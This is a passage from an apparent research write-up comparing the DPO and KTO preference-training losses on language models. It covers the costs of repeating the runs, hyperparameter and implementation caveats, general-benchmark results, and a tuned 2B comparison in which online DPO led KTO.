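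Repeating the comparison would be fairly cheap. On one H100 GPU, a 7B run took about 360 minutes for DPO and 460 for KTO. Running each method with five new seeds would take about 68 GPU-hours, or roughly $205 at the study's estimate of $3 an hour.

### Shared settings and a different reference point

Using the same learning rate for DPO and KTO may have held KTO back, since KTO's authors recommend 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ here. This may explain more of the gap at 7B than at smaller sizes, because LoRA training usually uses higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. DPO may also have done better with a different β. The study didn't tune either setting for either method, so its results apply to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1.

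The library's version of KTO may also differ slightly from the original. oxRL's documentation describes KTO as using a "moving-average KL baseline". The original estimate of the reference point $z_0$ needs at least two examples in each microbatch, which may not have been practical in the Qwen runs because they processed one prompt at a time and accumulated gradients over eight prompts.

A moving average changes more smoothly, but it lags when the model moves quickly away from the reference model. The effect on GSM8K is probably modest, since fixing $z_0$ at zero lowered KTO's score by only 4 points in the original experiments. Still, an effect of 2 to 4 points would be about as large as the gaps being compared here.

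All the models belong to one family, and one person designed, ran and analysed the experiments. The shared code and data remove some differences that complicate comparisons between laboratories, but a single fault can affect every method at once, as the sampler fault did.

### Little difference outside the training task

The choice between DPO and KTO made almost no difference on other tests. After training on GSM8K, the 1.5B models were evaluated on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test science knowledge and common sense. KTO averaged 59.44, DPO 59.24 and the untrained model 59.30. At 7B, KTO averaged 68.71, DPO 68.72 and the untrained model 68.93.

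The researcher tested five training methods at 1.5B parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Their scores were within 0.54 points of each other, with DPO at 26.50. The same methods had differed by 19 points on GSM8K.

These results are good evidence that brief training on school mathematics has little effect on a model's general knowledge under either loss. They are weaker evidence that the two losses are equally good, because neither moved the general scores by more than about 0.2 points, which left almost no training effect to compare. If the training data had covered science or common sense, the losses might have differed there too.

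### A tuned comparison on a 2B model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google and KAIST tested KTO on a model of similar size, Gemma 2B, but tuned each method separately. They carried out more than 3,500 training runs. They tried three values for each of three settings, so every method had 27 combinations. The highest learning rate was 10⁻⁵, which allowed them to test KTO at the higher rates its developers recommend.

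The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic-HH. The table shows how often a reward model rated the trained model's response higher than the SFT model's, on 200 prompts.

| Task | Judge | DPO | KTO | DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2B | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Summaries | 7B | 69% | 57% | 12 points |
| Anthropic-HH | 2B | 67% | 56% | 11 points |
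| Anthropic-HH | 7B | 69% | 59% | 10 points |

Each lead is 2.0 to 2.5 times its standard error. The two judges assessed the same methods on the same tasks, so the four rows amount to two comparisons, but together they make it unlikely that the leads arose by chance from the choice of prompts. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at about 70%, so random mistakes may have hidden part of the difference, though a consistent bias could have exaggerated it.

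DPO had an advantage here that it lacks in the other comparisons, because this was an online version that collected new preferences during training. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while new responses can reveal mistakes the model has only recently started to make. The study therefore shows that online DPO beat KTO on a small model, even when the search for KTO included higher learning rates. Measuring how much of the lead came from the loss would require training both methods on the same stream of new responses, with each pair split into separate examples for KTO.
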